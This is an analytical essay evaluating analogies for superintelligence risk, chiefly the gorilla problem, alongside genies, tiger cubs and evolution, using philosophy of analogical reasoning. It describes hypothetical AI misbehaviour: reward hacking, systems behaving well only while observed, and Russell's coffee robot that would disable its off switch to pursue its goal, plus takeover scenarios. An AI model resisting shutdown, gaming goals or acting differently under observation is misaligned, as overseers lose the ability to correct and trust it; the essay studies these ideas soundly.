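# Analogies for the risk from advanced AI: apes, genies, nuclear weapons and machines that game their goals

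## What does an analogy about AI risk claim, and how can it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and the companies that build them are working to make them more capable. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think that much stronger systems could cause a catastrophe for humanity. They worry mostly about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, so people usually explain the danger by comparing it to something more familiar. Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in his review *AI is Like…*, and four of the best known are humans and apes, a genie that nobody can call back, nuclear weapons, and existing AI systems that meet a goal as it was written but not as it was intended.

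The worry behind these analogies starts with how modern AI systems are made. Developers train a system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on some measure, and the developers then test it to find out how it behaves. The system may end up pursuing something other than what its makers or users want, which researchers call misalignment. In a weak system, misalignment is mostly a nuisance, because people notice the fault and retrain it.

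The worry that a strong AI system might not let people stop it rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes would both get further with more computing power, and neither could continue after being switched off. If a misaligned superintelligence did pursue such sub-goals, humans might be unable to stop it. This is why people speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

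A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Superintelligence may be a long way off, training may work better than people worried about AI risk fear, or an AI system may have no reason to care whether it keeps running. The four analogies support different steps, so someone can accept one and reject another.

### The four comparisons

Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival depends largely on what humans decide. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. People who draw the analogy with apes conclude that human survival would depend in the same way on an AI system that was more intelligent than humans by a similar margin.

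In stories, a genie grants a wish as it was spoken, which is often not what the person wanted, and the genie does not go back into the bottle. The analogy raises the question of whether people will ask an AI system for what they want, and whether they can undo the result.

The comparison to nuclear weapons is about the size of the harm. A large nuclear war would kill people in countries that took no part in it, and people who compare AI to nuclear weapons claim that an AI catastrophe would also harm people in countries that had no part in causing it. Many of them also want governments to respond to AI as they did to nuclear weapons.

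Existing systems that game their goals are evidence about whether the fault already occurs. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the literal goal or score but defeats its purpose, and reward hacking when it does so by exploiting the reward used in training.

The last comparison, between present-day AI systems and more capable future ones, is closer to extrapolation than to analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements look alike. By that definition, the physical differences between genies and AI systems don't count against the genie analogy. Present-day and future AI systems, though, are elements of the same kind, and the difficulty is whether a pattern seen at one level of ability continues at another.

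### What people use a comparison for

An analogy can be used in four different ways, and much of the disagreement over AI analogies comes from confusing them. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, quotes an example from the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. She relayed on a podcast the idea that training an AI system is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which could still tear off your face as an adult even if it was charming and you raised it as well as anyone could.

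As an *illustration*, the chimpanzee analogy helps a listener understand the unfamiliar idea that good behaviour early on can hide a disposition that shows itself later. It succeeds if the listener understands the idea, whether or not the idea is true. As an *argument*, it gives a reason to believe that AI systems will turn out this way, which requires them to resemble chimpanzees in the relevant respects.

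The third use, *proof that something is possible*, lies between these. One genuine case of a carefully raised creature mauling its keeper disproves the claim that such a creature could never harm its keeper, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The fourth use is *framing*, a choice of words, comparison or theme that makes some features of a subject prominent and leaves others out. The chimpanzee comparison emphasizes wildness and leaves out the fact that companies choose the data and the training for AI systems. A framing can change an audience's opinion a great deal, and surveys can measure by how much, but this effect is not evidence that the comparison is accurate.

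### How philosophers assess an analogical argument

Only the argumentative use needs a theory, and philosophers have long worked on one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha, a philosopher of science, starts from a simple form with a source S, the familiar case, and a target T, the case somebody wants to understand.

1. S resembles T in some known respects.
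2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something like Q.

The conclusion of an argument by analogy goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when they are true. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued by analogy that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. Later philosophers disagreed about how strong this argument was. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill dismissed it because he thought we knew almost nothing about the properties of planets that would matter. People disagree in the same way about analogies for superintelligence, and we know about as little about superintelligence as Mill thought we knew about the planets.

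Bartha gives two reasons why counting shared properties fails as a way to grade an argument from analogy. Mill, for example, thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share a further one is 0.9. The first reason is that there is no fixed way to count properties, so the ratio depends on how one lists them. The second is that the list is not a random sample, because an advocate of the analogy writes down similarities and a critic writes down differences.

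Formal resemblance is no better a basis for inference. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which led some scientists to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so Mars is more likely to have had life in that earlier period, even though it was less like Antarctica then.

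In 1966, Mary Hesse offered an alternative to counting similarities. She wrote the source and the target as two columns of a table. Relations across the table are similarities, such as the moons that Earth and Mars both have. Relations down a column connect features within a single case, such as having a moon and supporting life, if the two are related at all. For an argument from analogy to be acceptable, Hesse required observable similarities between the two cases, causal relations down the source column, and no known difference that affects the source's essential properties or causes. Her example of failing the third condition is the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid, which physicists used to develop the theory of heat. On her account, the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

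Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are close to right but too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy about things that have no observable properties. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning, as they attracted the electrical fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and this one, only that they occurred together. And whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion one is trying to draw. Bartha therefore sets two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target.

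An argument that meets both conditions still may not show that its conclusion is likely. Bartha says people use "plausible" to mean either that an idea has some degree of probability or that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. He thinks many good analogies in science establish only the second. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are weak compared with deduction or statistics, and people fall back on them when they do not yet understand a subject well enough for anything stronger.

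### Four questions, and a painkiller

These conditions turn into four questions that one can put to any comparison:

1. What conclusion does the comparison carry over from the source to the target?
2. What produces that conclusion in the source?
3. Is that cause present in the target?
4. Which differences between the two would block the conclusion?

The test asks for the conclusion first because, as Bartha points out, nobody can tell which differences matter until they know what the argument is for. The question about the cause in the source comes from Hesse's causal condition, in the looser form that also accepts a strong association like Franklin's. The questions about the cause in the target and about blocking differences split Bartha's second condition in two. "Nobody knows" is a permitted answer to any of the last three questions, but it limits the verdict to "worth investigating".

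A case from pharmacology, which Bartha also uses, illustrates the questions. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done until then. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects.

He concluded that meperidine would relieve pain. Whether it would also taste like morphine was a separate question, because taste has separate causes. He knew that morphine both relieved pain and made tails curl, but he didn't know the mechanism, so he had to suppose that something about its action on the body produced both effects. Meperidine's similar structure and the identical curled tail made it reasonable to think that the same cause was at work. A difference in the colour of the powders would not have mattered,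 but the inference would have failed if one part of the morphine molecule dulled pain and another curled tails, because meperidine might then have had only the second part.

So the guess was worth testing, but no doctor should have prescribed meperidine based on the guess alone. Trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that the drug was an effective painkiller.

The drug example also contains a second analogy, from animals to humans. Its shared cause is a nervous system that works in much the same way, and a blocking difference would be a human body that broke the drug down differently. Researchers cannot list every such difference beforehand. Bartha notes that one of the main reasons to test on animals is to catch reactions that no theory predicted.

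Schaumann could test his idea with another experiment, but nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. An analogy about one therefore tends to remain untested, as his idea was when he saw the tails, unless somebody finds evidence about the supposed cause in existing systems.

Answering the questions also tends to make the source unnecessary. Bartha makes the related point that in Aristotle's version of the argument, once a reasoner has the general rule that covers both cases, the conclusion about the target follows from that rule, and the reasoner could leave out the familiar case. In the same way, a fully successful analogy about AI would leave a causal claim about AI that people could debate directly, without the apes or the genie.

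### Barnett's complaint and Byrnes's reply

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, thinks people should go straight to that claim. He published his essay in January 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. It opens with ten comparisons by well-known figures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened building superintelligence to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The podcaster Rob Wiblin likened it to working out how an octopus will behave by studying only its ancestor, a sea snail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the example of an engineered virus that gets harder and harder to contain.

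Barnett does not mind any of these as a way to explain an idea, and he admits to using analogies himself. He objects to people using illustrations as arguments. Speakers often intend them as reasons, and listeners mistake them for reasons. Listeners then come away with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, though nobody has given them a model that supports it.

Barnett also thinks that people choose their analogies for effect. He asks why Cotra chose a baby chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, since people raise both. He grants that the chimpanzee serves well if she wanted to show that misalignment is logically possible. If she wanted to show that it is likely, he sees no reason to prefer the chimpanzee, except that it calls up a frightening image and the retriever a pleasant one.

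He says the same of a popular comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced people who do not aim to spread theirs. Training an AI system towards one goal might likewise produce a mind that wants something else. One could equally compare AI training with the learning a person does in a lifetime. Barnett adds an objection from Quintin Pope, another critic of such arguments. The evolution comparison treats ancient and modern humans as one trained system that moved to a new environment. Pope says they are better thought of as two systems that each learned in its own environment, so the difference between them is a poor guide to how a single system will behave after training.

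Barnett does allow one way to use comparisons as evidence. A forecaster can collect every relevant case, including the reassuring ones, and work out how often the feared result occurred, though few people who use analogies do this.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Barnett should have judged whether people were using each analogy to make a specific point or only to set a mood. Byrnes argued that future AI is like aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and very unlike each of them in others. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, even though a field can't be plucked. So nobody should accept or reject a source without considering the point it is used to make. Byrnes also objected that Barnett had taken his ten examples out of context, so readers couldn't tell whether their authors had used them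 well.

Barnett agreed that much depends on the point at issue, but he still thought people were selective about which analogies they challenged. He recalled, while calling his memory unreliable, that people in these circles push back harder when he compares AI to domesticated animals than when he compares it to aliens, even though nobody has ever met an alien. Another participant replied that listeners would understand from the word "alien" that they don't know what to expect, so it is less likely to make them overconfident than a comparison with familiar systems. Barnett doubted this because the word makes him think of a specific Hollywood figure that pursues some goal and shares none of our concepts.

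Byrnes seems right to demand that an analogy make a specific point, and the four questions in effect spell out that demand. But Barnett is more accurate about how people behave, and his golden retriever analogy suggests the useful habit of asking the questions again with a rival source and seeing where the answers differ.

The chimpanzee and retriever analogies differ over what makes an animal dangerous or safe. A chimpanzee raised in a house stays dangerous because upbringing leaves its inherited dispositions mostly in place. A retriever is safe largely because breeders selected for its dispositions over many generations. The question for AI is whether training shapes a system's dispositions or only how it behaves while somebody is checking. Training does change the system's internal numbers, which supports the retriever analogy. But developers select on the behaviour they can observe, so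 a system that behaved well only under observation would also be selected. Comparing AI to either animal can't settle the question, but experiments on AI systems might. In a comment on Barnett's post, Chris Leong recommended something similar, that a writer who uses an analogy should also give a plausible rival and explain where AI lies between the two.

Barnett would mostly like people to do without analogies, but David Manheim, another commenter, doubted that anyone can do so entirely. Barnett had written that he expected people to build AI systems to fill human-shaped roles, and that these systems would live among us as helpers and friends. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim answered that appealing to what seems straightforward hides the reasoning, whereas an open analogy at least lets people see the argument. Another reader thought Barnett's picture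 was comforting because it drew on the idea of raising children. Barnett answered that he had kept the passage in a separate section, as a picture for readers to compare with their own. After the criticism, he added a paragraph to the post saying that the passage was deliberately evocative and not an argument, which is the kind of label he wants other people to put on their analogies.

### The charge that "AI is different" cannot lose

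People who doubt the risk from AI also offer reassuring analogies, and those who worry about it usually answer that AI is different. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, a post on the same forum, argues that this answer supports most of the case for existential risk and that no evidence can refute it.

The post gives three exchanges. In the first, a sceptic says people can control AI because rulers controlled coerced populations for millennia. The reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. In the second, a sceptic says there is no reason to expect AI to single-mindedly maximise anything, since neither humans nor chimpanzees do. The reply is that enough intelligence finds ways to do so that we cannot foresee. In the third, a sceptic points out that no AI system is improving itself in a runaway loop, which was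 AgentMa's view in May 2026. The reply is that a system one step above current ones would get around the shortage of computing power that now prevents this.

According to AgentMa, people who reply this way exclude superintelligence from every class of things with a track record, treat intelligence as able to overcome any obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way their argument requires. AgentMa thinks a premise that no observation can contradict would explain why people who share the same facts put the risk anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. The post offers no data for that explanation. It also asserts that arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, but supports the claim mainly with another analogy, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likens today's AI debaters to Russian revolutionaries who argued about all the wrong things.

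The charge applies to some of the replies better than to others. Violence and surveillance presumably kept the coerced populations under control, along with enslaved people's need for food and fear for their families. Software does not eat and has no family, so "different" here names a cause that is missing in the case of AI, which is a legitimate way to block an analogy. This reply can also be tested, because people can find out whether the controls they do have over software, such as monitoring it and shutting it down, still work as systems become more capable. But no result would count against the reply "It will find a workaround that we cannot foresee", and AgentMa seems to be right about that one.

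An argument about AI risk is easier to test when it includes a date. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a group of forecasters responds to two sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". The forecasters expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that the limits the sceptics list no longer matter. This is clearly an "AI is different" argument, but ten years without such a loop would refute it, as long as the deadline stays fixed.

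*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the same two sceptics, instead argues that effects can arrive gradually and still amount to a change unlike any earlier one. This is logically sound, but it means that slow progress no longer counts against the claim, so the claim is harder to test than before.

In a comment on AgentMa's post, Vivek S accepted that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. He would not use them to judge whether AI will automate all human intellectual work. Electricity and television did not, but he said there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI might. He saw no good alternative to conceptual argument on human disempowerment, though he thought no approach to these questions was especially good.

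AgentMa had argued that historians with full archives still cannot agree on what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. A commenter on *But AI is Different*, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and declared an interest in the matter, gave a sharper answer. It argued that if history is that hard to interpret, classing AI with coerced populations is as poorly supported as exempting it from every comparison. Both sides would then have to accept wide uncertainty, which calls for caution because the stakes are lopsided.

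The symmetry holds, so the same four questions apply to the sceptic's precedents as to the apes and the bomb. But the step from uncertainty to caution needs more support than the comment provides. It assumes that precautions would work and would have small downsides compared with the harm they prevent, and someone who accepted the argument for uncertainty would be uncertain about that too.

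## What does the comparison with humans and other apes show?

The worry that more intelligent machines would hold power over humans is older than the comparison with apes. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised it on the radio and drew his comparison with the pig and the rat.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC Radio talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could control such machines by cutting the power at the right moments, he expected that humans would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us. Hardly anyone would deny that this could happen, he said, but nobody worries about it because people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without seeing them get much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines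 was much closer, by which he meant within a thousand years.

He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he presented on a BBC discussion programme at about the same time. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country has given up its machines for fear that they would come to dominate people.

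The best-known version with apes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise depend on a superintelligence. In his account, humans started with a modest advantage in general intelligence. This advantage gave them language, technology and complex societies, and it compounded because each generation built on the achievements of earlier ones. Bostrom also wrote that humans would have an advantage over the machine, since we "get to make the first move".

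Stuart Russell gave the comparison its usual name in his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He called the problem of creating something more intelligent than your own species "the gorilla problem", and joked that the gorillas had held a meeting about it and decided it was a terrible idea. He used the name again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where, according to a review on The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

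A year later Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out a much fuller argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Ngo named his argument "second species" because humans might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

### The argument in steps

Without Ngo's additions, the comparison amounts to this:

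1. Humans have far more power over gorillas than gorillas have over humans.
2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. People may build AI systems that are more intelligent than humans by a similar margin.
4. No difference between the two cases would stop greater intelligence from bringing power.
5. So those AI systems would have far more power over humans than humans would have over them.

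Nobody seriously disputes that humans have power over gorillas, and gorillas are no evidence about whether people can build a superintelligence. The comparison therefore depends on whether intelligence explains that power, and on whether AI and humans differ from humans and gorillas in a way that makes the analogy fail.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter" than humans. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for rows of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. Scott Alexander, who quotes the exchange in his *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, thinks Russell is plainly right for all practical purposes. The example proves that a species can be worse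 on one dimension and still dominate, but it doesn't show which of the other dimensions matter.

The conclusion is also only about power. Humans have hunted gorillas and cut down their forests, but have also set up reserves for them. A journalist for the NZ Herald wrote that solving what Russell calls the King Midas problem, in which a machine gets the wrong goal, would also solve the gorilla problem, because humans and AI would no longer be in conflict. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs a claim about the AI's goals, which the comparison with gorillas can't support.

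Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they will gain control of humanity's future as a result. In his conclusion, he assesses each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that people will build superintelligence and least confident that it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals.

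The argument needs all four claims to be true, so a reader who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument only about a 41 per cent chance. The comparison with gorillas is relevant to only one of the four, the claim that superior intelligence would lead to control.

Joe Carlsmith, whose engineered virus was among Barnett's ten examples, gives a short version of the argument in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Its premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic", but often uses it as an illustration when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

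### Intelligence or accumulated culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans came to dominate because they learn from each other and add to what they have learned, until a group knows far more than any member could work out alone. He disputes the claim that humans dominate because they are more intelligent, and argues that a human without knowledge passed down from others is not much more capable than other apes.

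Henrich's favourite evidence comes from stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Burke and Wills had brains as large as anyone's, but they did not know how to prepare the fern to remove its toxic effect. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and died.

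He also draws on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning by watching somebody else solve a problem. This supports Henrich, though a toddler's brain still has years of growth ahead, and adults are much further ahead of chimpanzees in solitary reasoning than toddlers are.

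There is good reason to keep both explanations. A chimpanzee raised in a human home learns very little of the culture around it, so the brain must matter. Human brains are larger, and children seem to have a built-in readiness to attend to speech and imitate people. Henrich himself describes a loop in which know-how favoured bigger brains and better social learners, who then produced more know-how. For most of human history, culture changed slowly enough for genes to adapt to it. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post on AGI and cultural evolution, gives the example of humans losing muscle strength as tools took over the work.

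The two explanations suggest different things to watch for in AI. If individual intelligence was decisive, the danger could come from a single system. Evolution seems to have made one modest improvement between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans, and a developer might make a similarly modest improvement and get a system that could outmanoeuvre everyone.

If culture and cooperation were decisive, one brilliant AI system on its own might be as helpless as Burke and Wills, because it would need tools, allies and unwritten knowledge. The risk would then depend on how many AI systems there were, how freely they shared what they learned, and how much of the economy they ran. People could limit all of these, at least in principle.

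That is less reassuring than it sounds, because software can share knowledge very easily. A child needs about twenty years to absorb a useful part of human culture, and most of what an expert knows is lost at death. But developers can copy a trained AI system, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Turing expected machines to take control because they would not die and could talk to each other. Those two reasons fit Henrich's theory better than they fit the gorilla problem. Ngo also expects replication and cultural learning among many AGIs to be important in getting from human-level systems to superintelligence.

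Culture would also help humans in a conflict with AI, though, which the comparison with gorillas obscures. Gorillas have no laboratories or governments, whereas an AI system in conflict with people would face a civilization. A system that surpassed any single person would not necessarily surpass all people working together with the help of other AI systems. The relevant gap is between AI and organized humanity, and the gap between a human and a gorilla is a poor measure of it.

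### Apes did not design humans

A commenter on *Are We Their Chimps?*, a forum post about the same comparison, objected that people will build superintelligence, whereas chimpanzees did not build us. Russell's joke about the meeting works only if we ignore this difference. The ancestors of gorillas never decided to create humans and had no say in what humans would care about. By contrast, AI developers choose the training data, test the result and can refuse to release it.

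This difference could block the argument completely if developers could reliably give a system the goals they wanted. The examples of the retriever and the chimpanzee don't settle whether they can, because selecting for good behaviour may produce a good disposition or only good behaviour under observation.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that it is also hard to know what to ask for. He imagines that ants had been able to align humans with ants, and writes memoirs by the humans who might have resulted. In one, the narrator is helping to build a bridge for the colony when he hears a call and runs to spear an anteater, which he considers evil incarnate, with hardly a thought for his own safety. Conitzer tries other ways of aligning humans with ants and argues that none is completely satisfactory, even from the ants' point of view. So humans have a real advantage over apes in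 being able to design their successors, but how much it helps depends on how well they understand what would count as success.

AI systems also learn from human data, whereas humans learned nothing comparable from gorillas. A system that has absorbed a large part of human writing will at least have representations of what people want. In his 2017 talk, Russell counted this as a reason for optimism, since so much writing describes people doing things and other people getting upset about it. But the same writing contains instructions for deceiving people, and a system can know what people value without pursuing it. The economist Edoardo Campanella, in a column for the Taipei Times (2024), sees AI's learning from human data as a threat. He expects AI to use our language and symbols to build its own culture, which would end humanity's monopoly on telling stories.

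A third difference is that humans and gorillas are both products of natural selection. Both need food and land, and both have ancestors that competed successfully for them. Much of the harm to gorillas happened because people wanted the forest. An AI system has no such ancestors and doesn't eat, although it uses electricity and land for data centres.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

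Several sceptics build on that last difference. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that our ancestors evolved both because they lived in groups where status helped them to have children, but that intelligence does not produce the drive to dominate. LeCun has since added that orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, lack the desire to dominate that social species have. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is a means of achieving goals, and that the goals come from elsewhere.

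Ngo partly agrees. He admits that his arguments about the goals of AGI may rely too much on treating it like a person, and he says that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. If that drive helped give humans their power over other apes, AI systems may lack part of the cause, and their intelligence alone would not be enough to support the gorilla problem's conclusion.

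The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that an agent may seek power simply because doing so helps it achieve its goal. Russell's well-known version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee would, if it planned well enough, have a reason to disable its off switch and stop anyone who might interfere, even without ambition, a fear of death or an evolutionary history.

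But Russell used the coffee robot to introduce his own solution, a robot that is unsure what people want. Such a robot would reason that a human will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong, and because it wants to avoid doing wrong, it would allow this. According to Russell, its incentive to do so depends directly on how uncertain it is about the real objective. So the coffee argument applies to systems that plan ahead towards a fixed goal, not to intelligent systems in general. Many researchers would add that AI is a tool, which pursues nothing until somebody uses it.

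LeCun and Pinker are therefore right that nobody can infer a wish to dominate from the history of apes, but they have not refuted the argument from planning, which does not rely on that history. Settling the matter would require evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals persistently enough for the coffee argument to apply to them, which the comparison with gorillas cannot provide.

### Ants, aliens, a tiger cub and a mother

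Several other comparisons also involve a stronger party and a weaker one, but the parties are different. Each fixes a flaw in the gorilla problem and usually introduces a new one.

In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Elon Musk said that people who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants. The physicist Stephen Hawking had earlier made the same point with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. The ant analogy adds indifference to the comparison with apes. It answers the objection that AI would have no reason to hate us, since the road builders had no feelings about the ants. However, road building has not come close to wiping out ants, which live almost everywhere and vastly outnumber people. The analogy supports the claim that a powerful agent can do great harm as a side effect, but it is weak support for predictions of human extinction unless one adds that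 an AI system's projects would leave no room for us anywhere.

Ngo borrows an example from Russell that adds advance notice to the comparison. A message from space announces that aliens will land some time in the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would surely prepare. The example is about how much effort to make under uncertainty, so it hardly matters what the aliens are like. But Ngo thinks it would be misleading to go further and argue that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1 per cent, because a chance that low would probably mean that the basic concepts were confused. The example also differs from AI because the aliens would arrive whatever people decided, while people could choose not to build a superintelligence.

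Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in 2025 that we are like somebody with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Like the lion cub and baby chimpanzee that Cotra described, the tiger cub adds the question of when to act to the gorilla problem, because it is safest to act before there is any sign of trouble. But a tiger is dangerous because of its teeth and muscles, and zoos keep adult tigers securely because people are more intelligent. The analogy therefore leaves out what makes the gorilla problem hard, which is that the stronger party would also be the more intelligent one.

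Later in 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton compared humans to a baby and advanced AI to its mother. He said that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and he proposed that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI. As in the gorilla comparison, the less intelligent party is at the mercy of the other, but the baby does well because its mother cares about it.

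The example of a mother and her baby shows that a gap in intelligence doesn't have to end badly for the weaker side. It gives no reason to expect that an AI system would care about people. Natural selection favoured parents who looked after children that carried their genes, and no such process connects an AI system to us. Hinton accepts this, so he presents maternal care as something to build into AI. Babies also grow up, and an AI system that cared for humanity as a mother does might expect us to grow up too, or might never allow it.

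In an interview with Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, Russell discussed a future in which AI systems understand people better than people understand themselves (Russell and Woodson, 2020). Such a system might refuse to tie our shoelaces so that we learned to do it, as parents do with their children. Russell doubted that humanity would want to be in the role of a child, or that short-sighted people would let an AI system refuse to help them. The comparison with parents raises a difficulty that remains even when the stronger party means well.

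All of these comparisons are about what happens between a stronger and a weaker party. The comparison of AI training with evolution, which Barnett and Pope criticized, also uses early humans as its source, but it is about how a trained mind comes to have goals that its training did not aim at. Humans stand for the AI system in both this comparison and the gorilla problem, but here natural selection stands for the developers, while in the gorilla problem gorillas stand for us. Someone can reject the evolution comparison's account of goals and still find the gorilla problem worrying. Ngo uses human evolution throughout his report and says that evolution and AI training "aren't fully analogous", but that humans are the best available example of general intelligence.

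### What listeners are likely to infer wrongly

Alexander wrote that *Human Compatible* makes the risk from superintelligence "not sound weird", and that he could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along. He was guessing how one reader would respond to the whole book. The claim that listeners draw the mistaken conclusions below is also a conjecture, though published responses to the comparison show that at least some people do.

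Russell's gorilla problem is about who holds the power, and the most likely mistake is to treat the comparison as a prediction of how AI systems would feel about us. In a commentary on the site of WUNC (2014), a public radio station, one writer took Bostrom to mean that gorillas survive through our goodwill, and wondered whether we would become the future gorillas. Danny Fortson, interviewing Russell about *Human Compatible*, doubted that a vastly superior AI would keep working for us, since "we're the gorillas in this scenario". Russell did not accept that machines would treat us as we have treated other species. The comparison suggests hostility because people have shot gorillas, but Russell blames the danger on badly chosen objectives.

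It is also a mistake to picture AI as a single rival species. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes his fears in their simplest form as an evolutionary worry that "a smarter competitor" will outmatch humanity. But AI systems come from several companies, run as many separate copies and work for people who disagree with each other. They may have no common interest, and some could help people restrain others. This offers only limited reassurance, because humans never acted as a bloc against gorillas either. Farmers, loggers and poachers harmed them while pursuing separate aims, without any plan. Ngo notes that his own argument leaves out similar dangers, such as AI gradually concentrating economic power.

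The word "species" also makes it harder to imagine any relationship but rivalry. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* treats AI as a major evolutionary transition, a biological term for when things that once reproduced independently combine into a larger whole and divide up the work, as single cells did when they formed animals. In an 1865 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler similarly described machines as extensions of the human body. Merging poses a different danger from competing and would call for different precautions, but it is not obviously safer, since a cell cannot leave an animal's body and the body routinely sacrifices cells.

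The comparison may also lead a listener to assume that people would have generations to notice they were falling behind. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and humans became a serious threat to other apes only late in that period. Russell did tell Fortson in 2019 that he expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, through steady advances. By that he meant within his children's lifetime, or about 70 to 80 years, and he added that he was probably wrong about the date.

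## Is advanced AI like a genie?

Noticing a danger early helps only if people can still stop it. Those who doubt that this will be possible with advanced AI often say that the genie will be out of the bottle. Others compare AI to a genie because it might cause a disaster by doing exactly what somebody asked.

These two images of the genie describe largely separate problems. A genie could understand its master perfectly but be impossible to recall, or it could misread every wish but return to its lamp when told. The problems also need different remedies. Careful wording does nothing about a model that criminals have already copied, and an off switch limits the harm from a bad instruction without improving the instruction.

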